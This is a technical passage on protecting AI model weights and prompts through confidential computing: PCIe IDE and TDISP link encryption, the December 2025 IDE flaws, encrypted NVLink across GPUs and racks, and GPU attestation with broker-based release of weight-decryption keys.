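### What IDE encrypts

A PCIe packet has a header, which gives its type, address and length, and often a block of data. IDE puts a 4-byte prefix in front and a 12-byte tag at the end. In the AES-GCM notation used earlier, it computes

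(C, T) = Enc_K(IV, prefix ‖ header, data)

IDE encrypts a packet's data but leaves its prefix and header readable, because switches need the address to route the packet. The tag covers all three parts, so the tag check fails if an attacker changes the address. An optional mode also encrypts part of the header, including some of the address. The prefix contains a bit that marks traffic belonging to a TEE, and the tag check also fails if anyone on the bus flips that bit.

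IDE's extra bytes take up little of the link's capacity. A packet with 256 bytes of data has about 24 bytes of header and framing, so the 16 bytes IDE adds make it about 6% longer. One tag can cover up to eight packets, which reduces the increase to about 2%.

IDE can protect a single hop or the whole route between the CPU and GPU. If it protects each hop separately, any switch on the route decrypts the packets, which exposes the data inside the switch. End-to-end protection avoids this, but the switch must then forward the encrypted packets unchanged.

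### How counters detect reordering

The sender and receiver each keep a 64-bit counter that forms part of the IV. They never send the counter over the bus, so the tag check fails if a packet is replayed or missing, as on NVIDIA's own channel.

IDE keeps separate keys and counters for writes, for requests that need a reply, and for the replies. A single counter wouldn't work because PCIe lets some packets overtake others to prevent deadlock. For example, a write may pass a read request that is stuck in a queue. But with separate counters, an attacker could change the order of a write and a reply without disturbing either counter.

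Suppose the GPU writes three blocks of an answer to the VM's memory and then replies to a query about whether it has finished. An attacker holds back the third write and lets the reply through, hoping the VM will read an old block. The reply's prefix guards against this by including the number of writes sent since the previous reply, which is three. The receiver has counted only two, so it reports an error, treats the stream as insecure, and drops further protected packets until someone sets the link up again.

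Each stream needs six keys, one for each of the three kinds of packet in each direction. IDE supports a second set of six, and a bit in the prefix shows which set is in use, so the two ends can load new keys while traffic continues and then switch to them.

### How SPDM delivers the keys

With IDE, a component called the TEE security manager, rather than the VM's driver, runs the SPDM handshake. *PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication* (Williams, 2025), a request to add the feature to Linux, describes how AMD runs this manager as firmware on a separate processor. Intel's version is the TDX Module, software that runs in a protected mode of the CPU.

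The manager sets up a link in four steps:

1. It opens an SPDM session with the device. The host relays the messages through a mailbox that it reaches with ordinary PCI configuration requests.
2. It generates the IDE keys and sends them to the device inside the encrypted session.
3. It installs the same keys in the root port, the CPU's end of the link. AMD's secure processor has a separate channel for this, shown in the slides of Kardashevskiy (2024), *SEV TIO*.
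4. It tells both ends to start using the keys.

The host could run the same protocol itself, but a confidential VM would have no reason to trust keys the host had chosen. According to Williams, all but one of the CPU architectures also lack a published way for an operating system to install keys in the root port.

### From unlocked to running

TDISP moves a GPU through a set of states to check that its settings are safe and that the VM has accepted the device, which an encrypted link alone doesn't prove. It can cover a whole GPU or one of the virtual devices into which some hardware can be divided.

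| State | Device settings | Access to the VM's private memory | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONFIG_UNLOCKED | The host can change them | None | The security manager asks the device to lock |
| CONFIG_LOCKED | Fixed while the VM checks them | None | The VM accepts the device and the manager starts it |
| RUN | Fixed | Direct reads and writes | The manager stops the device, or a fault occurs |
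| ERROR | No longer trusted | Blocked | The manager stops the device, which erases the VM's data and unlocks |

When the device locks, it returns a random number. The VM then obtains the device's certificates, its firmware measurements and a report of its settings, including the address ranges it occupies. If the VM accepts them, the manager sends a start request containing the random number. Without this number, a host could show the VM a safe configuration, then unlock the device, change a setting and lock it again before the start request arrived. Locking the device again produces a new number, so a start request containing the old one fails.

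Moving one of the device's address ranges while the device is locked or running forces it into the error state. Losing its IDE stream, for instance after a failed tag check, has the same effect. A hostile host can trigger either event at any time, but this only denies service.

### How the CPU checks each access

The CPU also has to make sure that a running GPU can access only the right VM's memory. It does this with its IOMMU, which translates the addresses in a device's requests and blocks requests that aren't allowed. The host normally controls the IOMMU's tables. If the host kept that control, it could redirect a GPU's write to a different page of the VM's memory, and IDE wouldn't detect it because the packet itself would be genuine.

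Intel gives the TDX Module its own set of IOMMU tables for traffic marked as belonging to a TEE. These tables use the VM's private page tables, which the host can't edit. The Linux patches that Xu (2026) describes in *PCI/TSM* hand the trusted part of each IOMMU to the module when TDX Connect starts. They also reserve for the module half of the domain numbers that the IOMMU uses to keep different users' cached translations separate.

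On AMD processors, the secure processor's firmware writes a protected table entry that ties the device to one VM. The IOMMU then checks each request from the device against the page-ownership table that SEV-SNP already uses. Kardashevskiy's Linux patch *coco/sev-guest* lets the VM send protected requests to this firmware to set up memory access. The VM still asks the hypervisor to attach, start and stop the device, but the hypervisor can't give the device access to private memory.

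### What changes compared with the staging buffer

| | Staging buffer | IDE and TDISP |
|---|---|---|
| Who encrypts | Software on the CPU, and engines inside the GPU | Hardware in the root port and the GPU |
| Who holds the keys | The VM's driver and the GPU | The security manager, the root port and the GPU |
| What the GPU can reach in the VM | Only what the driver puts in the buffer | The VM's private memory |
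| What the host's software can see | Ciphertext, lengths, queue pointers and timing | Much less, if the queues move to private memory |
| What a recorder on the bus can see | Headers, lengths and timing | Headers, lengths and timing |
| Main limit on speed | Encryption and copying on the CPU | The link itself |
| Required support | A confidential VM and a confidential GPU | Both, plus a suitable CPU, firmware, operating systems and any switch |

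Even with a staging buffer, the customer has to trust the CPU's security firmware, because it protects the VM. Direct access gives that firmware more to do, so a bug in it could also expose the link's keys or attach the wrong device. Direct access also makes a compromised GPU more dangerous. Such a GPU already gets the weights and prompts that the driver sends through a staging buffer, but with direct access it might also read the VM's disk key or TLS keys, unless the VM or the IOMMU restricts it to certain pages.

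Direct access should close many of the leaks that Gu and colleagues found if NVIDIA also moves its command queues and completion signals into private memory. It wouldn't stop a host from recovering prompts through the tokenizer, as in TDXRay, because that attack relies on observing the CPU. Someone recording bus traffic might learn slightly more with direct access, because direct transfers show which pages of the VM's memory the GPU is using, while transfers through a small pool of staging buffers keep using the same addresses.

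The potential gain in speed is large. A 16-lane PCIe 5.0 link carries about 63 GB per second in each direction. With 256-byte packets and a tag on each one, the ceiling for useful data is

63 × 256 / (256 + 24 + 16) ≈ 54 GB per second

NVIDIA measured roughly 4 GB per second through the H100's encrypted channel. Real transfers would fall short of the maximum rate, and in its white paper on SEV-TIO, AMD says only that direct access "can lead to I/O performance improvements".

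Direct access could also lift some software restrictions. It removes the main obstacle to letting CUDA programs register their own memory for the GPU to read. NVIDIA also lists GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card exchange data with GPU memory without passing through CPU memory, as incompatible with confidential mode. Restoring it would take more work, because the network card would also need to be trusted.

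### What ships now

NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs still used the staging buffer as of driver version 590. *Confidential AI with GPU Acceleration*, by Ferron-Jones and Middleton of Intel and NVIDIA, presents the buffer as the current solution for the H100, H200, B200 and B300. Its reference system uses fifth-generation Xeon processors. The paper describes NVIDIA's confidential computing and the newer Xeon 6 as architecturally ready to use TDX Connect once the software matures.

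*Announcing Intel® TDX Connect Support on Intel® Xeon® 6* announced hardware support and said that operating systems and devices would probably be ready later in 2025. It also said that NVIDIA planned to support direct access on Blackwell. In December 2025, Intel was still waiting for the first production release of TDX Connect, which it expected with version 2.1 of the TDX Module. A Blackwell system described as supporting direct access may therefore have capable hardware but still use a staging buffer. Customers with drivers later than 590 would need to check the release notes to find out which mode they are running.

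Linux is adding support in stages. Williams lists link encryption first, then the VM's ability to lock and accept a device, then private memory access, and then attestation. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, includes the first stage for AMD processors. It can authenticate a device and encrypt its link, which helps protect against hardware that records bus traffic, but it doesn't give the device access to a confidential VM's private memory.

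AMD's patches for the next stage date from the same month and were based on a development branch outside the main kernel, according to their cover letter. Intel's link encryption was also late. In March 2026, Xu was aiming for Linux 7.1 but called that target "quite aggressive". In May, maintainers accepted Gao's *coco/tdx-host* (2026) into the development tree for x86 processors. It adds a virtual device that lets Linux communicate with the TDX Module, but it does not add link encryption. Cloud companies can run their own kernels, so their private deployments could be ahead of the public kernel.

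The newest rack-scale systems don't use PCIe as their main CPU-to-GPU link. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin connects its CPUs and GPUs with a 1.8 TB-per-second version of NVLink, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the system encrypts data moving between them. That would provide the same kind of protection as IDE, but customers would depend on NVIDIA's own design for the link.

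AMD has similarly replaced the PCIe link between its MI455X accelerator and the CPU with its own Infinity Fabric, which runs at 256 GB per second in both directions combined, according to the hardware site Chips and Cheese. AMD (2026) advertises attestation, memory encryption and "universal link encryption" for the rack that uses the chip. The brochure doesn't mention TDISP or specify which links are encrypted, so it doesn't establish that a confidential VM can give an MI455X direct access to the VM's private memory.

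### The flaws disclosed in December 2025

Four Intel employees found three flaws in the IDE specification, and the flaws became public on 9 December 2025. Each flaw may let a receiver accept old or misdirected data even though the encryption is intact. The descriptions below draw on AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) and the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025).

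CVE-2025-9612 lets an attacker on the link reorder packets without detection. AMD and the US National Vulnerability Database (*CVE-2025-9612 Detail*) say replay may also be possible, while the CERT Coordination Center mentions only reordering. Packets of the same kind share a counter, so swapping two of them should still fail the tag check. The attacker more likely changes the order between packets of different kinds, such as writes and replies.

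CVE-2025-9613 involves the numbers that PCIe uses to match replies to requests. PCIe calls these numbers tags, but they are unrelated to AES-GCM's tags. Suppose an attacker delays the reply to request 5 until the request times out. The sender reuses the number for a new request, and then the old reply arrives. Because the old reply is genuine, it passes the cryptographic check, and the sender accepts it as the answer to the new request. AMD warns that the data could end up in the wrong security context, which could mean another VM.

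CVE-2025-9614 can occur when a device moves from one VM to another. If the hardware doesn't clear delayed writes and replace the keys properly, a write from the first VM's session may take effect in the second VM's.

Intel (2025) and AMD rate all three flaws as low severity, at 1.8 out of 10. An attacker needs physical access to the link or high privileges on the host, and Intel considers the attacks highly complex. The rating partly reflects the usual assumption that an attacker with such privileges already controls the machine. But confidential computing is meant to protect against that attacker, so the need for host privileges is less reassuring here. The attacks' complexity and limited expected damage are better reasons for the low score.

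PCI-SIG, the group that maintains the PCIe standard, has drafted a correction for versions 6.5 and 7.1 that manufacturers can also apply to version 5 hardware. The CERT Coordination Center advises users to install firmware updates from their suppliers, because operating systems may be unable to detect the flaws. Intel published guidance for each flaw and recommends the first production release of TDX Connect as an extra defence against CVE-2025-9614. AMD said its EPYC 9005 processors might be affected and promised more details.

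The CERT Coordination Center lists Intel and AMD as affected and NVIDIA as unaffected, but gives no reason for NVIDIA's status. The status of 19 of the 25 organisations on its list, including Microsoft, Google and Amazon, was unknown at publication. The flaws don't affect the encryption on NVIDIA's staging-buffer channel, which doesn't depend on IDE. A cloud provider that switches to direct access will need corrected hardware or firmware at both ends of the link.

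## Protecting traffic between several GPUs

The staging buffer and IDE protect only the path between the CPU and a GPU. Many models don't fit on one GPU, so several GPUs have to share the work and exchange data. Qwen3.5-397B, for example, has 397 billion weights. At one byte each, they take up 397 GB, more than twice the 183 GB of usable memory on a B200. GPUs in the same server exchange data over NVLink, so encrypting PCIe doesn't protect this traffic. The data usually goes through NVSwitches, separate chips that pass data from any GPU to any other.

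### What the GPUs send each other

A common way to split a model is tensor parallelism, which divides each layer's weights among the GPUs. If X is the list of numbers entering a layer and W is the layer's weights, two GPUs can each compute half of the product:

X·W = X_1·W_1 + X_2·W_2

Suppose X is (3, 2) and W is (4, 5). The first GPU computes 3 × 4 = 12 and the second computes 2 × 5 = 10. They exchange these partial results and add them to get 22. This exchange, called an all-reduce, happens at every layer and every step (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*). In a model with 80 layers that represents each token as 8,192 two-byte numbers, the GPUs combine at least 1.3 MB of intermediate results per token, while the token itself takes up about four bytes when it crosses PCIe.

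An attacker who recorded this traffic could learn a lot about the prompt. If the model's weights are public, the attacker could run every possible first token through the first layer, see which one matches the recording, then do the same for the next token.

A private model's weights are harder to recover. In the example above, an attacker who sees the 12 and knows the input was 3 can work out that the weight is 4, but in a real layer each partial result mixes thousands of weights, and some steps aren't simple multiplication. Still, a long recording of the traffic would show what enters and leaves each layer, which is far more than an attacker could learn from the model's answers. Some training methods also send the weights themselves between GPUs.

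Other ways of splitting a model produce less traffic. Pipeline parallelism puts whole layers on different GPUs and passes results from one GPU to the next. The GPUs communicate less often, but the data they send are just as sensitive.

### One GPU per confidential VM

NVIDIA's first releases avoided the problem by allowing each confidential VM only one GPU. That GPU sends nothing to other GPUs, and its firewall blocks them from reading its memory over NVLink. Someone with access to the circuit board could record only encrypted PCIe traffic. Attestation has to cover only the CPU side and one GPU.

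The drawback is the limit on model size. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, but a model with 70 billion two-byte weights needs 140 GB. Compressing the weights to four bits each reduces that to 35 GB, which fits. By August 2025, NVIDIA also let an operator run several confidential VMs on one server, each with its own GPU, but those GPUs couldn't exchange data directly.

Gu and colleagues describe what secure transfers between GPUs would require. Each pair of GPUs needs its own key, so a server with eight GPUs needs 28 keys. A GPU can't read another's protected region, so the sender must encrypt the data and put it in a staging buffer in the small unprotected part of GPU memory. The receiver then copies the ciphertext and decrypts it into its protected region. Doing this for every all-reduce would add encryption and copying at every layer of the model.

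### Protected PCIe on Hopper

NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode for Hopper GPUs gives one confidential VM all eight GPUs on a board and the four NVSwitches that connect them. Traffic between the CPU and the GPUs still goes through encrypted staging buffers, but traffic over NVLink is unencrypted. When NVIDIA announced the mode's general release for eight-GPU H100 and H200 systems with driver version 570, it said it had removed NVLink encryption to improve performance.

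Giving the whole board to one VM keeps other customers off the links. The host's software also shouldn't be able to read the traffic, because the VM controls the switches. This makes the mode a reasonable defense against a dishonest administrator who works remotely.

The mode offers much less protection against someone who can attach equipment to the board. Gu and colleagues warn that an attacker with access to the switches, or to the links leading to them, could read or alter the data the GPUs exchange. These links don't use AES-GCM tags, which would reveal changes to an intermediate result. Gu and colleagues couldn't test such an attack because their server didn't support confidential mode with several GPUs. Such an attack would probably be harder than recording PCIe traffic, because NVLink is faster and is NVIDIA's own design, while anyone can buy a standard PCIe analyser.

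If the model fits on one GPU, customers can reduce the exposure by running a separate copy on each GPU. The GPUs then have little need to exchange prompts or intermediate results. Customers with larger models have to trust whoever controls physical access to the server.

### Why attestation must include the switches

An NVSwitch in Protected PCIe mode handles unencrypted data, so a switch with malicious firmware could copy or change it. NVIDIA therefore extended attestation to measure the configuration of the switches as well as the GPUs. Its August 2025 release notes list a separate verification program for this mode.

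For an eight-GPU server, the customer needs valid evidence from 12 devices besides the CPU. Checking only one GPU would be unsafe because, if the host had started another in unprotected mode, the host could read that GPU's share of the weights and everything the other GPUs sent to it.

The customer also needs to know that the attested GPUs are connected to the attested switches. On PCIe, the session keys defeat a fake card that relays the handshake. Unencrypted NVLink has no such keys to tie a switch's signed report to the data passing through it. Each chip's report could identify its neighbours so that the verifier can check that the reports agree. Even then, attestation wouldn't detect a passive tap on the wires, since every chip would still be genuine and running the right firmware.

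### Encrypted NVLink on Blackwell

Blackwell has encryption hardware built into NVLink that runs at close to the link's full speed, according to NVIDIA's reply in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* In its guide to Grace Blackwell systems, NVIDIA says the protection covers both confidentiality and integrity. Someone tapping the links should therefore see only ciphertext and the amount and timing of the traffic, and any changes to the data should be detectable.

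Encrypted NVLink between Blackwell GPUs became available well after NVIDIA first described it. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed a Blackwell mode with up to eight GPUs and encrypted NVLink among the modes NVIDIA "currently supports". But according to the release notes from the same month, each confidential VM could use only one Blackwell GPU, a limit described as temporary. In the forum thread, a user who gave a VM eight GPUs reported that NVLink didn't appear, and NVIDIA replied that a later release would support it. A user later confirmed that eight B200s worked with driver 590.

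In 2026, Asad and Grunseid ran models on eight B200s with encrypted NVLink and found that the encryption reduced bandwidth by roughly 10% to 18%. In July 2026, NVIDIA listed support for up to eight GPUs on both the B200 and the newer B300. These sources show that the feature works in practice, but not that it is secure. Asad and Grunseid measured only performance and assumed that the protection worked.

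NVIDIA has published few details of how the encryption works. Users in the forum thread asked for technical documentation, but the replies didn't provide any. The protection depends on whether the switches hold keys. If each link between a GPU and a switch is encrypted separately, the data are unencrypted inside the switch, so the customer still has to attest the switch. If the encryption runs from GPU to GPU, a malicious switch can only delay, drop or misdirect traffic. PCIe IDE supports both approaches. NVIDIA's July 2026 description of attestation mentions evidence from the GPU and the CPU but not the switches, which isn't enough to establish whether the switches hold keys.

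| Arrangement | GPUs per confidential VM | What someone tapping the GPU board could read | What attestation must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single GPU (Hopper or Blackwell) | 1 | PCIe ciphertext | CPU side and one GPU |
| Protected PCIe (Hopper) | 8 | PCIe ciphertext, and everything the GPUs exchange | CPU side, eight GPUs and four switches |
| Encrypted NVLink (B200 and B300) | Up to 8 | Ciphertext on PCIe and NVLink | CPU side and every GPU, plus the switches if they can decrypt |

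Confidential containers run each group of programs in its own small VM. In its list of platforms for these containers, NVIDIA requires all GPUs on a server to be in confidential mode and assigned to one VM, so an operator can't use this setup to divide a server's GPUs between two customers.

### Functions lost with several GPUs

Switch multicast is the main feature lost in confidential mode. It lets a GPU send one copy of its data to the switch, which duplicates it for all the other GPUs. Without multicast, a GPU that needs to reach seven others has to send seven copies. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks multicast on Blackwell, and that programs relying on it instead use a slower method or one that doesn't need multicast. One such program, in the FlashInfer library, combines an all-reduce with the next step of the calculation.

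Encryption could explain the multicast restriction on Blackwell, because seven receivers can't all decrypt the same ciphertext if each pair of GPUs has its own key. But NVIDIA also lists six multicast functions as unsupported on Hopper, where NVLink is unencrypted, so encryption can't be the reason there. NVIDIA doesn't give a reason in the release notes.

Protected PCIe has several other restrictions:

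- NCCL, NVIDIA's library for exchanging data between GPUs, is the only communication library it supports.
- GPUs can exchange data directly only over NVLink, so a customer can't move this traffic to a direct PCIe route.
- Separate programs can't share GPU memory through CUDA's interprocess communication functions. This affects serving software that runs one program per GPU.
- Programs that synchronise a single calculation across several GPUs in a particular way fail with a memory error.

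Some of these restrictions no longer apply on Blackwell. Asad and Grunseid found that a custom all-reduce using interprocess communication worked on their B200s in confidential mode.

### Protection across a whole rack

Rack-scale systems extend NVLink beyond a single server. A Vera Rubin NVL72 rack contains 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in 18 compute trays, plus nine trays of NVLink switches, according to The Decoder's *GTC 2026* (2026). About 5,000 copper cables connect them. Encryption matters more here than on a single board because the data travel further and pass through more parts that a technician might replace.

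Keys and evidence are also harder to manage in a rack. If every pair of GPUs needed its own key, a 72-GPU rack would need 2,556 keys, compared with 28 for an eight-GPU server. Each compute tray is a separate computer with four GPUs and two CPUs, so a customer using the whole rack would need evidence from all 18 trays and proof that they belong to the same protected group. Otherwise, the host could include one unprotected tray and read whatever the others sent it.

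NVIDIA announced this kind of protection for Vera Rubin NVL72 in January 2026. VentureBeat reported that the system encrypts every bus across the GPUs, the CPUs and NVLink. CRN Asia reported that partners would begin offering the system in the second half of the year, and in March NVIDIA (2026) said the platform's chips were in full production. NVIDIA's current product page describes the rack as a single security domain. Even with the chips in production, customers may not be able to use this feature yet, since encrypted NVLink on the B200 arrived later than the hardware. Most of the public evidence for the rack comes from NVIDIA's own statements and news reports about them.

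In October 2026, NVIDIA extended confidential computing to the older Grace Blackwell NVL72 rack and to eight-GPU Rubin systems with x86 processors, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). Google Cloud is extending its support to machines based on the GB300 version of the rack. The article doesn't say whether a customer can use all 72 GPUs as one protected group, or what protects the CPU side. Grace is NVIDIA's own processor, so it can't use Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, which the earlier systems depended on.

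NVIDIA plans to extend NVLink further. The Decoder describes a system that joins eight racks, with 576 GPUs in total, using copper and optical links. NVIDIA has built a prototype. Confidential mode won't necessarily cover the whole of a larger NVLink network.

### Traffic between servers

When NVLink doesn't connect two servers, their GPUs have to communicate over an ordinary data-centre network. Large training runs depend on this, and so do some chatbot services, which process the prompt on one server and generate the answer on another. The first server has to send its KV cache, which contains information about the prompt, to the second.

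Without GPUDirect RDMA, which confidential mode rules out, the data can still travel safely by a longer route:

1. The first GPU encrypts the data and sends them to its confidential VM through the staging buffer.
2. The VM decrypts them, encrypts them again with a network key, and passes the ciphertext to the network card.
3. The second VM decrypts the data, encrypts them for its own GPU, and places them in another staging buffer.
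4. The second GPU decrypts the data into its protected region.

In confidential mode, data sent between GPUs in different servers go through three rounds of encryption and decryption, and both servers' CPUs have to handle every byte. Asad and Grunseid call transfers between servers structurally harder in this mode and did not measure them.

The GPU's session keys protect only the first and last parts of this route. The software in the VMs has to encrypt the network traffic, for example with TLS, and each VM has to check the other's attestation before sending anything. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* states that confidential containers do not provide network security outside the hardware enclave. If the customer's software sends intermediate results over the network unencrypted, the host can read them even when all PCIe and NVLink traffic is encrypted.

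## Attestation and the release of weight-decryption keys

Encryption on PCIe and NVLink does little to protect weights sent to the wrong machine. A model owner who rents a server can't inspect it, and the operator could supply an ordinary VM, a GPU with confidential mode off, or firmware with a known vulnerability. The owner therefore sends the weights encrypted and withholds the key. A key broker, a program running somewhere the owner trusts, releases the key only after the server has produced signed evidence of its hardware and software. The owner then relies on the chip makers, whose keys authenticate the evidence, rather than on the operator's word.

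### The GPU's identity and its five certificates

NVIDIA burns a private identity key into fuses in each H100 during manufacture. According to Nertney, it is a 384-bit elliptic-curve key, and NVIDIA destroys every other copy. Customers have to take this on trust, and anyone with a copy could impersonate that GPU.

The GPU signs its reports with a second key, the attestation key. Gu and colleagues describe how the GPU derives it by mixing its fused secret with hashes of certain firmware:

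attestation key = derive(fused secret, firmware measurements)

The GPU repeats this at every full reset and gets the same key unless the firmware has changed. An attacker who stole the attestation key through a bug in old firmware would therefore not have the key for the patched version.

The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, which begins a chain of five certificates.

| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | What it certifies |
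|---|---|---|
| Attestation | GPU | The key that signs reports |
| Device identity | GPU | This particular GPU |
| Provisioner | Driver | The NVIDIA authority that signs device certificates |
| Model | Driver | The authority for this GPU model |
| Root | Driver, but the verifier uses its own copy | NVIDIA's top-level authority |

The verifier, the program that checks the evidence, replaces the root certificate because a compromised driver could otherwise supply a false root and matching forged certificates. It also checks NVIDIA's online revocation service for any certificate in the chain that NVIDIA has withdrawn. Revocation matters because the certificates may never expire in practice. In Intel's (2026) sample result for its attestation service, the GPU's chain expires on 31 December 9999.

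### Comparing 64 measurements with NVIDIA's lists

Once the chain passes, the verifier requests the GPU's attestation report. The report contains 64 records, each with a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. A separate block lists the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card.

The verifier uses these versions to download two lists of reference measurements from NVIDIA, one for the driver release and one for the VBIOS. NVIDIA signs both lists, and the verifier checks their certificates too. It then compares the records with the values the lists allow. If any record doesn't match, the verifier concludes that the GPU is not in the expected state.

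NVIDIA's remote service may be more lenient. As Nertney described it in 2023, the service applies a further policy after the comparison and can accept evidence with known mismatches. An owner who wants an exact match has to read the detailed results as well as the overall verdict.

The "driver" measurements are also easy to misread. In the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported that the check still passed after they loaded a modified NVIDIA kernel module. The reply explained that the GPU measures its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but not the driver itself.

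The GPU's attestation evidence does not cover the driver. This is a serious gap, because the driver holds the SPDM master secret and can derive all 44 session keys. A malicious driver could give those keys to the host, and the GPU's evidence would still pass verification. The CPU's evidence therefore has to cover the driver.

### Checking locally or through NVIDIA

NVIDIA offers three ways to check the GPU's evidence. The ratings in the table come from NVIDIA's *Integration Options*.

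| | Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) | Local verifier | Trust Outpost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who compares the measurements | NVIDIA | A program the customer runs | A system on the customer's premises |
| Source of reference and revocation data | NVIDIA | NVIDIA | Stored copies of NVIDIA's data |
| NVIDIA's security rating | Highest | High | High |
| Dependence on the network | High | Medium | Low |

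With NRAS, software in the VM collects the evidence and sends it to NVIDIA, which returns a signed token with the results. The service runs in an attested enclave, according to NVIDIA's *Introduction*. On the same page, NVIDIA warns that it collects IP addresses and each GPU's unique identity, which means the company can learn something about where its customers use their GPUs.

NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows that the local verifier makes the same comparison but still contacts NVIDIA for reference lists and certificate status. This conflicts with the comparison page, which says local checking has no network dependencies after setup. A verifier could work offline from saved data, but Nertney warns that it might then miss a recent revocation. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* says that Trust Outpost keeps copies on the customer's premises and requires an agreement with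 NVIDIA.

NVIDIA ranks its remote attestation service, NRAS, as the most secure option in the page title *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. The ranking makes sense if the alternative is a verifier inside the VM that the owner is trying to check, because an attacker who controlled the VM could fake the result. It is less convincing if the owner runs the local verifier on a trusted machine elsewhere, because both methods use NVIDIA's reference lists and the remote service adds another system that the owner has to trust.

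The remote service can also delay a deployment. Intel's attestation service checks the CPU's evidence itself and normally forwards the GPU's evidence to NRAS. If NRAS doesn't respond, Intel issues no token for either the CPU or the GPU.

### When the GPU becomes ready

Published accounts differ on the order of key agreement, checking and the "ready" flag that lets a GPU accept work. The following order fits the evidence best:

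1. The GPU starts and checks the firmware of its first security processor, the FSP.
2. The driver loads in the confidential VM and gives the GPU the GSP's firmware. The FSP checks the first stage, and the driver and the GPU then agree on SPDM keys.
3. The GSP's main resource manager starts.
4. The VM collects evidence, and a verifier checks it.
5. Someone sets the ready flag, and the GPU accepts work.

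Gu and colleagues are inconsistent about the order of the second and third steps. A reply in the forum thread *Why SPDM session must be established before GSP-RM boots* supports the order given here, explaining that the CPU encrypts every later boot command to the GPU, so the two need keys first. The VM therefore has an encrypted channel to the GPU before anyone has checked the GPU's evidence. This is safe as long as the VM has no secrets to send.

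In the documentation for its current attestation software, NVIDIA says that passing attestation doesn't set the ready flag, and that the user or the system managing the VM has to set it. Google Cloud tells users to do this with a command after every reboot. The flag causes confusion because NVIDIA's operations guide describes it as the driver's record of whether the infrastructure has passed attestation.

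In *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), the security company CENSUS evaluated H100 servers on Google Cloud with a test program that confirmed the GPU was ready before requesting its attestation evidence. The hardware evidently permits both orders. Checking the evidence first is safer, because a mistake in the VM's software then can't send data to an unchecked GPU.

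The GPU's report doesn't include the flag, as CENSUS notes, so a remote owner can't use it as evidence. The owner protects the weights by withholding the decryption key until the checks have passed.

### Releasing a key, step by step

Suppose a company has encrypted 140 GB of weights with a key W and stored the file on the operator's disk. The company runs a key broker on its own premises. In the reference design from NVIDIA, an agent inside the confidential VM requests the key from the broker. The example adds a common way of delivering the key safely, using Intel TDX on the CPU side:

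1. The VM starts, and its driver agrees on session keys with the GPU. The agent creates a temporary key pair, with a public key p and a private key s that never leaves the VM.
2. The agent asks the broker for W. The broker replies with a challenge n, a random number that it has never used before.
3. The agent requests evidence from the CPU. TDX lets a VM include 64 bytes of its own data, and the agent fills this field with a hash of the challenge and its public key.
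4. The CPU adds measurements of the TDX Module, the VM's firmware and the software the VM has booted. A quoting enclave, a small Intel program that runs outside the VM, signs the result, called a quote.
5. The agent requests a report from the GPU containing the same challenge n. It sends the quote, the GPU's report and p to the broker.
6. The broker checks the signatures, certificates, measurements and challenge in both pieces of evidence. It can send the GPU's part to NRAS, as NVIDIA describes for the open-source broker Trustee.
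7. The broker compares the results with the owner's policy. If they pass, it encrypts W with p and sends it to the VM.
8. The agent recovers W with s and decrypts the weights in the VM's private memory. It sets the ready flag, and the CUDA driver sends the weights to the GPU.

Two short formulas give the bond between the evidence and the key:

data in quote = H(n ‖ p)

message to VM = Encrypt_p(W)

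The host relays all these messages but can't use them. If it resends old evidence, the challenge in that evidence won't match the current one. If it replaces p with a key of its own, the hash no longer matches the one in the signed quote. It can't decrypt the encrypted copy of W without s, which exists only in that VM.

The usefulness of the evidence depends on the policy used to check it. A strict policy might require an exact hash for the VM's software, debugging switched off, confidential mode on, and a minimum firmware version for the GPU. A broker that checks only for an overall "pass" could miss important warnings.

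A broker that checks only a token's overall status could miss problems recorded in its details. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a token format and includes a sample token with a favourable overall status. The sample's details mark the CPU's security updates as out of date and list two Intel security advisories. They also show that the verifier found no reference values for the GPU's fuses or for some of its firmware. The sample data are invented and mix Hopper and Blackwell model names.

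### An alternative without a broker

CENSUS compares the broker with a virtual TPM (vTPM). A TPM is a security chip that stores keys and records hashes of the software a computer starts, and a vTPM does the same in software for one VM. The VM can create its own disk key and have the vTPM release it only when the recorded hashes are correct.

This lets the VM restart without contacting anyone, but the owner can't later revoke the key. With a broker, the owner can refuse the next request, although a VM that already has W in memory can keep using it. The drawback is that the VM can't start work if the network or the broker fails.

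Who runs the vTPM matters more than either of these differences. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) warn that the host's operating system and hypervisor have full access to a vTPM run by the cloud provider. A weight key stored there would be exposed to the adversary that confidential computing is supposed to stop. Some newer designs avoid this problem by running the vTPM inside the protected environment.

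### Valid evidence from two different machines

In the example, the CPU's quote and the GPU's report contain the same challenge, which shows that both are fresh but not that they come from the same machine. A genuine GPU signs whatever challenge it receives, and none of the GPU claims in Intel's sample identifies the CPU that the GPU works with. A host could therefore pair a quote from server A with a report from a GPU in server B.

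Putting both results in one token doesn't solve this binding problem. Intel's service collects the VM and GPU evidence independently, and according to its documentation, the GPU can be on a local or remote server. The token shows that a genuine VM and a genuine GPU exist, but not that the two are connected.

Honest software in the VM can ensure that the GPU's attestation report describes the GPU that will receive the weights. The driver has an SPDM session with one GPU, and if it requests the report inside that session, the report describes the GPU that holds the session keys. The CPU's quote then has to show that the driver and the agent are the approved versions.

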